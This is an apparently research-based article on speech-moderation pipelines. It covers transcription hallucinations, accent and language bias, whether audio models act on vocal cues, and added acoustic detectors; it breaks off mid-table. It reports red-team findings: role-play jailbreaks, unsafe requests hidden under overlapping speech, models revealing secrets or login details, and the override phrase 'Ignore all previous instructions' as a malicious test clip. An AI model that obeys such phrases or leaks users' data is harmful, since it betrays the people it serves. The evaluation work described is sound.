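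Invented text is much more common when a recording contains no speech. Zolkepli tested five versions of Whisper without first filtering out silence. The large-v3 version, which people download about 4.6 million times a month, wrote words for 62% of silent clips, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other sounds. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) got text from the same version for 40.3% of inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rates depend on the sounds, the settings and what researchers count as text. Counting punctuation would raise large-v3's rate in Zolkepli's test to 100%, because it wrote at least a full stop for every clip.

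Most of the invented text is probably too bland to trigger a text classifier, but it can still hide other sounds. A moderator who reads "thank you for watching" has even less reason to suspect a scream than one who sees an empty transcript. The recognizers can also invent offensive text. Ramesh and colleagues found that they produced transcripts for some children's videos with no speech, and a few of those transcripts contained hate speech.

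Whisper tends to invent the same phrases repeatedly, so Barański and colleagues listed them and removed them from finished transcripts. Others have changed Whisper itself. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes adjusting the model's internal calculations, which cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% without any loss.

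A recognizer that writes words for fewer non-speech sounds may also miss more real speech. In Zolkepli's test, the version that made this error least often did so for only 9% of the non-speech sounds, but it recovered 41% of the short phrases in a test of real words, compared with 70% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a sound or word was repeated several times, which could be dangerous if someone is shouting "stop, stop, stop".

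Zolkepli avoided much of this trade-off by training Whisper on clips with no speech and clips in which a synthetic voice said the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version produced text for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. But it still produced text for 48% of real recordings without a voice, so an operator would also need a separate speech detector.

### Who bears the errors

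A 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues first drew wide attention to unequal error rates in the United States. It found large gaps in word error rate between African American and white speakers across five major speech recognizers, according to *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026).

Text classifiers can add to this disadvantage. Many are more likely to label African American English as toxic, so they may wrongly flag a Black speaker even when the transcript is accurate. Classifiers that use the audio can be biased too.

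Research on other groups is less consistent. Most of the studies that *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews found more errors for women than for men, but some found no difference or more errors for men. Recognizers also tend to do worse on spontaneous speech than on speech read aloud. A recognizer tested on people reading prepared sentences may therefore seem more suitable for game chat than it is.

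Error rates can differ much more between languages. Ye and colleagues at TikTok compared their audio model with two public models of similar size on FLEURS, a multilingual test of read speech. The table shows six of the 18 languages. The figures are word error rates for some languages and character error rates for others, so small differences between languages don't mean much.

| Language | TikTok's model | Gemma-4-E2B-it | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B |
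|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 4.7% | 9.8% | 14.8% |
| English | 6.5% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| Chinese | 11.3% | 21.5% | 5.3% |
| Filipino | 18.3% | 21.9% | 67.1% |
| Turkish | 20.4% | 16.5% | 76.0% |
| Arabic | 45.5% | 22.1% | 70.3% |
| Average of all 18 | 13.5% | 16.0% | 41.2% |

TikTok's model had the best average but made twice as many errors in Arabic as Gemma, so the difficulty of the language doesn't fully explain its Arabic result. Changing the recognizer won't help everyone, though. *Beyond Word Error Rate* reports errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic that all eleven recognizers made.

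Averages can also hide languages in which a recognizer barely works. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 20 clips in each of 58 languages and found a character error rate of 7.5% in the typical language, but a mean of 30.5% because the rate was extremely high in some languages. A version adapted for Malay matched large-v3 in English, with a word error rate of 3.5%, but its character error rate in the typical language was over 100%. An operator who checked only the English result would miss this.

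A recognizer may not support languages such as Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole at all, in which case there is no WER to report. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes an open recognizer for more than 1,600 languages, which could fill many of these gaps. An operator would still need a text classifier that works in each language.

Many people switch languages within a sentence. According to *Back to Basics*, speech recognizers often select one language at the start, then drop words from the second language or replace them with similar-sounding nonsense. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a paper about speech that mixes English and Yoruba, gives the example of a Yoruba sentence containing "chalkboard". One system transcribed the word correctly, but five others missed it, with results such as "chopper" and "chobod". An English insult could disappear from a transcript in the same way.

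When transcripts of a group's speech have a high error rate, the errors could hide abuse by its members, produce false flags against them, or both. The error rate therefore doesn't show whether the group is moderated too much or too little. If abuse mostly happens between speakers of the same language, missed abuse would also leave the group less protected.

Bad transcripts may influence human moderators too. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed videos of a talk with accurate or faulty subtitles to 207 people in the United States. Viewers rated both the speakers and the content lower when the subtitles had errors. The effect was similar for the accents tested, but people whose accents cause more errors would be affected more often. The viewers weren't moderating anything, so it's unclear whether a moderator reviewing an appeal would be influenced as much.

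### Meta's test with corrected transcripts

Text classifiers often flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as women, Muslims or gay people, because abusive sentences in their training data mention those groups so often. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2025) tested how much transcription errors contribute to these false flags.

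The researchers used 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox, Meta's multilingual dataset. Before seeing the automatic transcript, three people per language listened to each clip and recorded whether it was toxic and which groups it mentioned. They judged 21% of the transcripts inaccurate and corrected them, then discussed the clips they disagreed on.

The researchers compared four classifiers:

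| Classifier | What it learned from | What it received in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ETOX | Nothing (it is a list of toxic words) | Transcript |
| Detoxify | Text | Transcript |
| MuTox-ASR | Text and speech | Transcript |
| MuTox | Text and speech | Audio and transcript |

Each classifier's threshold was set on separate data, with the aim of matching the word list's precision. When a clip mentioned a group, false alarm rates rose for ETOX and MuTox-ASR, which already had high rates, and fell for Detoxify and MuTox, which already had low ones. Detoxify and MuTox also flagged none of the 48 clips that the annotators couldn't classify.

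MuTox raised fewer false alarms than MuTox-ASR, which had similar training, and this suggests that the audio helped to prevent them. But Detoxify also did well on false alarms with only a transcript, so a good text classifier may be able to avoid them too. MuTox had the lowest overall F1 of the four systems, and having fewer false alarms doesn't make it a better choice than MuTox-ASR for a platform that worries more about missed abuse.

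Bell and colleagues then reran the three transcript-based classifiers on the corrected transcripts. The classifiers' F1 scores rose slightly, but their false alarm rates on clips that mentioned groups hardly changed. A harmless Spanish clip, in which the speaker says that someone was a very bad person who killed many Jews, shows why this might happen. A classifier that has learned to associate the word "Jews" with abuse could flag the sentence even if the transcript is accurate.

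Bell and colleagues conclude that improving classifiers would reduce this bias more than improving transcription. That is reasonable for English and Spanish, where most of the transcripts were already correct, but they acknowledge that better transcription might help more in languages with worse speech recognizers. They did not test for statistical significance, and the clips lasted only 2 to 8 seconds and included many fragments of sermons and Bible readings. Their conclusion is about false alarms on clips that mention groups, so it provides little evidence about how often transcription errors hide slurs.

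### Would better transcription close the gap?

Better transcription helps most when the original transcripts are bad. Text classifiers did far better with accurate transcripts on DeToxy-B, the older English dataset, which had been poorly transcribed. The gain was much smaller in Meta's test, where about four-fifths of the transcripts needed no correction. Some tasks also tolerate errors fairly well. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that recognizing emotion from transcripts was robust to relatively low word error rates.

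TikTok's results suggest that accurate transcription isn't enough for good moderation. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of their audio model with the same design, starting point and total amount of training. They devoted more of the first version's training to transcription and more of the second's to different audio tasks, including answering questions about recordings.

| Measure | More transcription training | More training on other audio tasks |
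|---|---|---|
| Error rate, harder English test | 12.85% | 12.89% |
| Error rate, multilingual test | 20.29% | 29.90% |
| Score on audio questions (MMAU) | 43.0 | 72.5 |
| PR-AUC, sexual content | 0.459 | 0.565 |
| PR-AUC, violence | 0.517 | 0.580 |

The version that transcribed more accurately was worse at moderation under both policies. This is good evidence that operators shouldn't choose an audio model for moderation by its word error rate. On violence, the gap between the two versions was three times what TikTok gained by replacing transcripts with audio, so how developers train an audio model may matter as much as whether operators use one.

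The second version may have done better, despite its extra transcription errors, because it had more practice at interpreting sound, so the comparison doesn't show that accurate transcription makes moderation worse. Ye and colleagues report no confidence intervals for this comparison. If the uncertainty was similar to that in their test of transcripts against audio, the difference on sexual content is probably real, but the difference on violence is less certain.

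TikTok's comparison also doesn't show that better transcripts wouldn't help a transcript-based system. Both versions had access to the audio, so neither depended on a written transcript the way a text classifier does. To test whether better transcripts help, TikTok would have to give the same text classifier transcripts of different quality, as Meta did.

Transcription and the ability to answer questions about audio can also improve together. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues added a training task in which the model heard the start of a recording and predicted the words that came next. Its multilingual error rate fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, and its score on audio questions rose from 34.2 to 52.5. Later training in following instructions raised that score to 72.4 but also raised the error rate to 33.9%. Developers may therefore need to check transcription again after each training stage.

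Operators could also measure the errors that are most likely to change a verdict. *Beyond WER* (2026), which tests software for writing medical notes, reports a separate rate for lost or added negations, such as "no fever" becoming "fever":

negation error rate = conversations with a reversed negation / all conversations.

*SMART* (2026) proposes a broader measure that counts only errors that change the meaning. A platform could adapt these methods by recording how often its software misses or wrongly adds slurs, threats and ages in each language it moderates. People would have to check a sample of recordings by listening to them, including some with empty transcripts.

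## Do models that hear the audio act on it?

An audio model can encode a cue such as a child's voice, and even name it correctly when asked, without acting on it. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 90% of children's voices when researchers asked whether the speaker was a child or an adult. When the same voices asked for help that could be unsafe for a child, only 0.5% of its replies took the speaker's age into account. Newer systems do better, but in a September 2026 test, only 11 of 23 acted on the sound of a call in ways that its words couldn't explain. Most of this evidence comes from voice assistants, so it applies only indirectly to moderation.

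### Harmless words that need a different answer

The Qwen3-Omni figures come from VoxSafeBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues with 22 tasks in English and Chinese on safety, fairness and privacy. In one tier of tasks, the risk is in the words, as when a user asks for dangerous instructions. In the other, the words are harmless and the right answer depends on the speaker, the delivery or the surroundings.

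For the harmless requests, a reply counted as acting on the cue if it gave a warning or refused because of the cue. To check that the requests called for caution, the researchers gave three text models a written description of each cue ("The speaker is a child"). They then asked the audio models directly about each cue, using the same recordings.

| Cue | Gemini-3-Pro names it | Gemini-3-Pro acts on it | Qwen3-Omni names it | Qwen3-Omni acts on it | Best text model acts on a written description |
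|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child is speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 90.0% | 0.5% | 92.5% |
| The speaker is angry | 64.3% | 16.3% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 88.8% |
| The speaker slurs their words | 92.5% | 76.1% | 61.2% | 12.6% | 100% |
| A child is in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Other people can overhear | 91.5% | 94.3% | 61.0% | 14.3% | 100% |

People identified each of these cues at least 91% of the time, so the recordings were clear enough. Most models acted on slurred speech more often than on any other safety cue, while anger was among the cues least likely to prompt action. GPT-4o Audio named slurred speech 92.8% of the time but acted on it only 2.7% of the time.

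Some of the gap seems to come from whether a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A version of Qwen3-Omni that does this was only slightly better at identifying a child in the background (96.0%) than the version that doesn't, but it acted on the cue 49.3% of the time, compared with 0.5%.

The recognition figures may be too high. The questions directed the models to the cue and listed the possible answers. Also, two weaker models scored about 1% on whether the speaker was a child or an adult, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that nearly every clip had a child speaking. A model that tended to answer "child" would then have scored well even if it could barely tell the two apart. Similarly, a model that added a warning to every reply would have done well on the safety tasks.

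Most of the voices were synthetic, with deliberately obvious cues, and Wang and colleagues expect subtler cues to be harder. It's also debatable whether an assistant should treat a question about a kitchen knife differently when the speaker sounds angry, since people get angry while cooking.

In one task that comes close to moderation, models must judge whether a clip is suitable for teaching, for example when sexual moaning runs under an explanation of physics. Gemini-3-Pro was right 66.3% of the time and GPT-4o Audio 39.5%. Here the models often failed even to recognize the sound. When asked whether the background contained sexual or otherwise unsafe sounds, Gemini-3-Pro was right only 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o Audio 38.5%, compared with 97.5% for people.

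Overlapping speech caused a different problem. The researchers hid an unsafe request behind a harmless one. In 47% to 78% of the cases where a model answered unsafely, depending on the model, it would have handled the hidden request safely if it had heard that request alone. A model's refusals in ordinary conversation are therefore weak evidence that it will refuse when two people talk at once.

### The gap between the tiers

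The fairness tasks compare the tiers more directly. A model receives accounts from two people that are identical except for a trait such as gender or accent, and it should decline to prefer either person. On English-language questions about criminality, Gemini-3-Pro declined 97.3% of the time when the accounts stated the trait in writing, 90.1% when a recording stated it in words, and 27.9% when only the voices or background sounds differed.

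For several models, the unfair answers matched common stereotypes significantly more often than they contradicted them. A moderation model that responds more strongly to voices could therefore become less fair, so an operator needs to check both whether cues change its verdicts and which ones do.

The models also had trouble using voice identity to protect a secret. In recordings by 18 real people, one speaker told the assistant a secret and asked it to tell nobody. Then either the same person or someone else asked for the secret. Even Gemini-3-Pro, the best model, revealed it to the wrong person about 36% of the time in English and 50% in Chinese.

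Role play and similar tricks were better at getting unsafe answers from the models when typed than when spoken, partly because the models gave shorter replies to speech. But Gemini-3-Pro disclosed structured personal data, such as login details, in 77.7% of cases with clean audio, compared with 23.9% with text. Good results on written prompts are therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to speech, even when the words contain all the information it needs.

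### Comparing a call with its own transcript

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) describes VoxParity, a test that also includes ordinary calls, so a system can't score well just by reacting to everything. Each of its 183 scenarios keeps the caller's words fixed and, with one exception, changes the sound so that a different action is correct. In one, a medical monitor beeps in the background as a customer agrees to have their electricity disconnected on Friday. By Mangla's reading of the UK energy regulator's rules, the agent should put the disconnection on hold.

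The agent must choose from a menu of actions, and software checks its choice. A high score alone wouldn't show that the agent used the sound, since a good language model can often guess the right action from the words. Mangla therefore ran each system on both the recording and the exact transcript. He did the same with a words-only pipeline, in which Whisper transcribes the call and a text model chooses the action. The gain from hearing is

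gain = (system on audio − system on transcript) − (pipeline on audio − pipeline on transcript),

where each term is an average score between 0 and 1 on calls with a cue. Qwen3.8-Omni scored 0.56 on audio and, by implication, about 0.30 on transcripts. The pipeline's own difference was 0.01, which leaves a gain of 0.25.

The pipeline's difference was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.02 to 0.05). Whisper left out every added hesitation, 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events. A recognizer that kept the hesitations did no better, with a difference of −0.02. When Mangla added automatic tags for emotion and sound events to the transcript, the difference rose to 0.06, with an interval starting at 0.00.

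That small improvement matters for moderation because tags are a simple way to extend a transcript pipeline. But the text format wasn't the main obstacle. When Mangla also gave the text model the exact transcript and the written instructions used to generate each voice, such as how strongly the caller should sob, it scored 0.76. No audio model scored above 0.57 without help. No real tagger has those instructions, so 0.76 is an upper limit, but the result suggests that much better descriptions could make transcripts far more useful.

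### Which systems passed

Eleven of the 23 systems that could accept both audio and a transcript had a gain clearly above zero. The 23 included seven production real-time agents, and only one of those had a clear gain: Google's Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live, at 0.15. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 and its smaller version did not. Mangla couldn't test GPT-Live because it hands such actions to a text model.

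A stricter measure counts a scenario only if the system acts correctly on every version of the call. The best system, gemini-3.7-flash, did so in 35% of 130 scenarios. The words-only pipeline did so in 5%, and only because Whisper's transcripts sometimes differed between versions.

All 28 systems that Mangla tested, including five that couldn't accept a transcript, were more likely to miss a need for protection than to overreact. When the sound indicated a need for protection, they carried out the routine request 41% of the time, and they took an unnecessary protective step on 12% of ordinary calls. Compared with the same systems' results on transcripts, audio reduced dangerous errors by 12 percentage points without increasing overreactions. If this carried over to moderation, using the audio would reduce under-enforcement without increasing over-enforcement.

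Mangla estimates that perfect recognition would have raised the scores of the four best systems by only 0.04, while always making the right decision would have raised them by 0.28. All four identified the beeping medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway and none put it on hold.

The type of feeling also mattered. These four systems followed the words alone in only 6% of cases when they recognized panic, gasping or grief, but in 52% when they recognized quieter states such as confusion, resignation and sarcasm. Such models may therefore be worse at acting on bullying that relies on sarcastic praise than on a caller's terror.

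Part of the problem may be missing instructions. On emotional calls, the four leading systems had a gain of 0.33 where the instructions included the relevant rule and no gain where they didn't. Adding the missing rule raised the share of correct actions by 17 points in both models Mangla tried. He based the added rules on the intended responses, which probably made the task easier, but the result still supports stating explicitly how tone should affect a decision.

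Mangla works alone, and others need to confirm the details of his results. Nearly all the recordings use one synthetic voice. He planned only the pass-or-fail verdicts in advance, so the findings about types of feeling and stated rules are exploratory. He also cites a much smaller study by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou with similar findings. In its three scenarios, four real-time agents acted on the words, although three of them reliably recognized the distress, fear or sarcasm in the voice.

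### What happens inside the models

Several studies have tried to find where in a model a cue stops affecting the answer. They often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers inside one layer. If the probe can predict whether the speaker is whispering, that layer contains information about whispering, but the model may not use it.

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) probed four models using recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles. In all four, a probe on the later layers of the audio encoder identified the style about 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. One of the models was Whisper, so even a speech recognizer encodes much of the delivery that it leaves out of the transcript.

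The other three models can describe what they hear but did much worse than the probes when asked about the tone. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 54% of the time, Chroma 23% and Qwen2-Audio 20%. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles in which it was spoken, including laughing and whispering. A moderation system built on such a model would treat a joke between friends the same as a real outburst, just as a text classifier would.

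The models differed in how well they retained information about style. In Chroma, the probe's accuracy fell from 85% in the audio encoder to about 58% at the start of the next part the researchers examined, then partly recovered. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it declined gradually from 81% to 74% through the language model. Qwen2-Audio preserved the style best in its later layers, with accuracy staying at about 78% to 80%, but it was the worst at describing the style.

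### When text contradicts the voice

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, tested six audio models on recordings paired with text that contradicted the voice, such as a statement that the speaker is a man when the voice is a woman's. The models' answers followed the text 78% of the time on average. This average excludes SALMONN because the researchers had scored its run differently. Text had much less influence on questions about sarcasm, where the six models followed it between 21% and 65% of the time.

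A model may follow the text at a high rate because it can't interpret the sound, rather than because the text suppressed it. Phi-4-multimodal, for example, followed the text on 93% of the emotion questions, but it could name the emotion from the voice alone only 13.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

The evidence of suppression is stronger for Qwen2-Audio. Probes identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the middle of the audio encoder onward, and it was still available where the sound enters the language model. Banerjee and colleagues call this information speaker identity, but recognizing gender is much easier than recognizing a particular person.

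They then tried to change the model's answers. Amplifying the audio signal inside the model didn't help. Blocking the final answer's direct access to the false statement had no effect either, apparently because the statement had already influenced the words in between. When the researchers blocked that indirect route while the model wrote free descriptions, the share that repeated the false statement fell from 100% to 38% for emotion and 43% for gender.

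This is better evidence about cause than a probe can provide, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its answers changed. But they tested only one model, with few examples. The same blocking would also weaken true statements, so a platform that gives its classifier both the audio and a transcript couldn't use it as is.

### Where the studies disagree

Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured how much recordings help 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared each recording with a synthetic voice reading its transcript, and tested whether adding the recording to the written transcript improved the answers. On questions about a whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion, the recording added 8 to 10 percentage points for the average open model and 24 to 28 for Gemini. On questions about patterns within a recording, such as which word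 the speaker stressed, it added about 3 points for the open models and 23 to 26 for Gemini.

Peng and colleagues also found information that the models didn't use. In Gemma-4 12B, a probe identified which of two segments had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time, while the model was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. In many cases the information faded in the language model's early or middle layers. But in Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe at the last layer still found a drawn-out word 96.2% of the time, although the model answered only 37.1% of those questions correctly.

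No single explanation fits these results well. Koduru and colleagues credit Qwen2.5-Omni's better descriptions of tone to its training in producing speech as well as text. That may be part of the reason, but this training apparently doesn't teach a model to use every feature of a voice, since the same model was right only 54.3% of the time on the pitch comparisons, close to chance.

The probes also have an unfair advantage because researchers train them on correct answers for each cue. For the pitch comparisons, Peng and colleagues also gave the probe the start and end of each segment, which the model had to infer. Some of the gap between the probes' results and the models' answers may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much information a model has but doesn't use.

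### Training can improve the use of sound

Peng and colleagues then trained two models on about 104,000 questions and 219 hours of audio. They added small sets of adjustable weights to the layers where information about the voice was fading, and left the original weights unchanged. To stop the models from getting worse at understanding words, they minimized

L = L_CE + 16 × KL,

where L_CE penalizes wrong answers about the sound, and KL measures how far the model's answers to questions about content have moved from the original model's.

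| Model and type of question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B, whole recording | 34.7% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-4 12B, patterns within it | 35.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, whole recording | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, patterns within it | 34.0% | 78.4% |

Accuracy on questions about the words stayed within one point of the original. Without the KL term, it fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen. The models also benefited more from the original recording, which suggests that they had learned to use the sound and weren't just guessing better from the words.

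The improvement didn't transfer reliably to other tasks. On seven tasks involving emotion and sarcasm in conversation that the training questions didn't cover, accuracy rose by 4.3 points for Qwen but fell by 4.1 for Gemma. A company that trains a model to compare pitch can't assume the model will get better at detecting bullying.

Which part of the model is trained also seems to matter. Koduru and colleagues trained only the network that connects the audio encoder to Qwen2-Audio's language model, and the model's descriptions still depended almost entirely on the words. This is consistent with TikTok's result, in which most of the gain on sexual content came after it trained the language model too.

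### What carries over to moderation

These studies mostly test how assistants respond to requests or answer general questions about audio, not how moderation classifiers perform. An assistant's main job is to help with the request, which may be why it answers a child's question even when it could recognize that the speaker is a child. A moderation classifier has no request to fulfill, so if an operator asks it only whether a child is speaking, the recognition figures are more relevant than the figures for safe replies.

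But an operator that asks a general model whether a clip breaks the rules still needs the model to take the sound into account in its decision, and general models did this badly on ToxiAlert-Bench. A policy that states which cues matter and how they should change the verdict may help such a model.

Specific questions may also work better than an open request to describe the voice. Asking gemini-3.7-flash for a short description before it acted raised its score by only 0.03. In 30 cases where it followed the caller's words rather than their voice on an emotional call, its description had understated or mislabeled the caller's state, such as by calling a sobbing caller "stressed and weary". In 22 of those cases, the model chose the right cue when given a list. An operator could therefore ask about each cue separately and have another program apply the rules, though none of these studies tested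 that arrangement on moderation.

Before paying for an audio model, an operator could adapt Mangla's stricter test. The operator would collect pairs of recordings with the same words but different correct verdicts, such as a joking and a serious "You're dead when I see you tomorrow", and count how often the classifier got both right. A text classifier would score zero if the two transcripts were identical. A classifier that flagged clips at random could score up to 25%, so an audio classifier would need to score clearly higher.

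## What detectors can be added to a transcript pipeline?

An operator can keep its transcripts and add information about the sound in four ways. It can write labels such as "[crying]" into the transcript, run an acoustic classifier beside the text classifier, combine text and audio features in one model, or add an audio classifier that was also trained on a related task, such as spotting keywords. No public study appears to have compared all four on the same recordings. With any of these designs, most of a good detector's flags could be wrong because harmful speech is rare. In a live call, people hear a sound before software can classify it.

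| Design | What it can recover | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled transcript | Any cue that has a label, such as laughter or a child's voice | Cues without a label, or with the wrong one |
| Acoustic classifier in parallel | Sounds without words, and types of voice | Harm that depends on words and sound together, unless a rule covers the combination |
| Text and audio in one model | Combinations, such as kind words in a contemptuous tone | Combinations that were rare in its training data |
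| Audio classifier with a related training task | Words and delivery, without a full transcript | Cues that its training labels ignored |

### Writing the sound into the transcript

With a label, the threat from the game chat might become "[laughing] You're dead when I see you tomorrow." A joking and a serious version would then have different transcripts, so the text classifier could classify them differently. The operator could keep its text tools but would have to train the classifier to interpret the labels.

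*Beyond Text* (2026), a paper on judging emotion in dialogue, describes a simple way to produce such labels. Software measures the volume, pitch and speaking rate of each utterance, and how much each of these varies. It then labels each of the six measurements very low, low, moderate, high or very high, according to where it falls in the range. A language model receives these labels as text.

The descriptions don't cover a sneer, a second speaker or a gunshot. They also depend on the comparison group. If the software compares all speakers with one another, a woman's normal voice may count as high-pitched while a man's raised voice counts as moderate. Comparing people with their own earlier speech would avoid this, but the software may have no earlier speech from a new user.

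In *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM*, Thebaud, Lu and colleagues (2025) add tags for age, gender and emotion. They train only small networks that connect an audio model to a language model, so an operator could add tags without retraining either large model. How much the tags help depends on their quality. In Mangla's test on phone calls, automatic tags improved a transcript-based system only slightly, while detailed descriptions of each voice helped a lot.

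### A second classifier for the sound

The system in *AudioGuard* sends each recording down two paths. On one, a sound classifier gives scores for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire, screams and sexual moans. On the other, Whisper transcribes the speech and a text model checks it for 15 kinds of harm. Written rules then combine the scores. A rule against sexual content in a child's voice might be

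child's voice ≥ 0.5 and sexual content ≥ 0.5.

A clip with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 would trigger this rule, while the same words in an adult voice would not. The operator can change a rule without retraining either classifier, and a moderator can see which scores triggered it. But a rule can use only the scores the classifiers produce, and the sound classifier produces none for sarcasm or menace.

On spoken clips in the paper's own benchmark, the system was right 83.2% of the time and Gemini 3 35.7%. An answer counted as right only if it identified both the type of speaker (by name, for celebrities) and the harm in the words. When judged on the words alone, Gemini 3 scored 93.4% and AudioGuard's text model 93.6%. The lead therefore came almost entirely from recognizing voices, which the sound classifier was trained to do and some general models are trained to refuse.

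For clips without speech, the paper reports 87.6% for AudioGuard and 74.9% for Gemini 3. On clips from a test of the speech generator ElevenLabs, it reports that AudioGuard got both parts right 89.0% of the time but the sound part right 79.0% of the time. At least one of these last two figures must be wrong or use a different definition, because any clip with both parts right also has the sound part right.

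The thresholds also need care. AudioGuard's average accuracy on its own benchmark was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, but 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9. Adding a classifier can also add false alarms. Suppose the text classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless clips and the sound classifier 2%, and their errors are independent. If either can trigger a flag, the combined rate is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 3%.

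If a rule requires both, the rate falls to 0.02%, but the system then misses any harm that only one of them detects.

Running two models also means processing the audio twice. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* avoids this by using Whisper's encoder for both the transcript and a safety classifier. The classifier returns a verdict in 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics card because it doesn't have to wait for the transcript. In the company's test, it missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones.

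The test gives little evidence about whether the classifier can detect tone, because actors recorded the clips in studios and much of the malicious speech was obvious from its words, such as "Ignore all previous instructions." The classifier also pads or trims each recording to 30 seconds and averages the encoder's output over the whole length. That suits a request that is harmful throughout, but a one-second scream would make up only about a thirtieth of the average.

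### Combining words and tone in one model

A fused model can learn combinations of sound and transcript features that nobody wrote a rule for. Amazon's toxicity service, for example, extracts features from both and combines them with the context of the conversation to produce its scores, according to AWS's November 2023 service card, *Transcribe Toxicity Detection*.

The card gives accuracy figures that the developer documentation lacks. The service correctly labeled at least 94% of harmless speech from every demographic group tested. With a threshold of 0.6, it caught at least 61% of toxic statements about each of 13 identity groups. Those statements were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence that the service can recognize hostile tones in real speech. AWS doesn't report how accurate the service would have been using the text alone.

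A model given two kinds of information may still rely mostly on one. When Lin and Emmanouilidou combined emotion recognition with Microsoft's audio moderation model, the combined model usually gave the emotion features a weight below 0.2. This fits the small improvement they found.

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested audio language models on 24,000 versions of 100 harmless dialogues, each version with one unsafe turn added in a synthetic voice. The models judged the dialogues from the audio, the transcript or both. The audio added evidence beyond the words, but using both inputs didn't always help. Some models followed the text, and in some cases one input interfered with the other. An operator should therefore test a model on both inputs together, text alone and audio alone before paying to run both.

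### Learning from words without a transcript

In the fourth design, the classifier is also trained on a second task, called an auxiliary task. In *Voice Toxicity Detection Using Multi-task Learning*, Nandwana, He and colleagues (2024) trained a Roblox model to classify toxic speech and transcribe only the toxic keywords. This takes less computing than a full transcript and still gives moderators a specific word to cite. Training on toxicity classification significantly improved keyword detection, and Roblox reports that training on keyword detection also improves classification.

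Liu and colleagues, whose classifier learned to represent speech as a text model represents its transcript, minimized

L = α × L_classifier + (1 − α) × L_text.

The first term penalizes wrong verdicts, and the second penalizes a mismatch between the audio and text representations. Of the values tried for α, 0.1 worked best, which put 90% of the weight on matching the text. After training, the classifier needs only audio. But training it to match the transcript may make it less likely to represent tone, which the transcript doesn't record.

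### ToxiAlert's two outputs

ToxiAlert, which Ba and colleagues trained on their dataset of harmful words and delivery, uses a different auxiliary task. The classifier learns where the harm lies as well as what kind it is. It has two small networks, or heads, that use the output of the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0.

ToxiAlert's source head gives one score for harmful words and another for harmful delivery. The scores are independent, so both can be high. The category head divides a total of 100% among seven kinds of harm and a safe category. For a contemptuous "nice job", the source head might give 0.1 for words and 0.9 for delivery, while the category head assigns 85% to sarcasm. An operator could run ToxiAlert alongside its transcripts and use the source scores to tell moderators whether to read the transcript or listen to the clip.

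Ba and colleagues trained the model in three stages:

1. They trained the source head while the category head stayed fixed. They used only sarcasm, horror and sexual content, the categories in which harm can lie in the words, the delivery or both, along with some safe clips.
2. They fixed the source head and trained the category head on all seven kinds of harm and some safe clips. Mistakes on rarer categories counted for more.
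3. They trained both heads together on the full dataset, minimizing 0.2 × L_source + 0.8 × L_category, so mistakes about the category mattered more.

They also built each training batch from three clips per category, which stopped the safe clips from dominating.

The full model chose the right category for 80.04% of the test clips. Accuracy fell to 75.04% without the source head, 78.25% when everything was trained at once, and 78.34% without the balanced batches. The test set has about 6,500 clips, so the source head added more than 300 correct answers, too many to be explained by which clips were in the test set.

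This is good evidence that labels for the source of harm are worth collecting, at least for a dataset like this one. The benefit might be smaller on real speech, since nearly all the clips that were harmful only in delivery were synthetic.

ToxiAlert's balanced accuracy was only 72.29% on DeToxy-B, the older dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic clips caught and the share of harmless clips passed, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o Audio scored 69.20% without training on Ba and colleagues' data. DeToxy-B contains mainly harmful words, so this test can't show whether ToxiAlert's ability to detect harmful tone transfers to real voices.

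### Roblox's classifiers

Roblox runs an audio classifier on a large platform and has published three versions of the model. The peak traffic figures are for Roblox's own systems, which may differ from the published versions.

| Version | Languages | Parameters | Training speech | English recall at 1% false alarms | Peak requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
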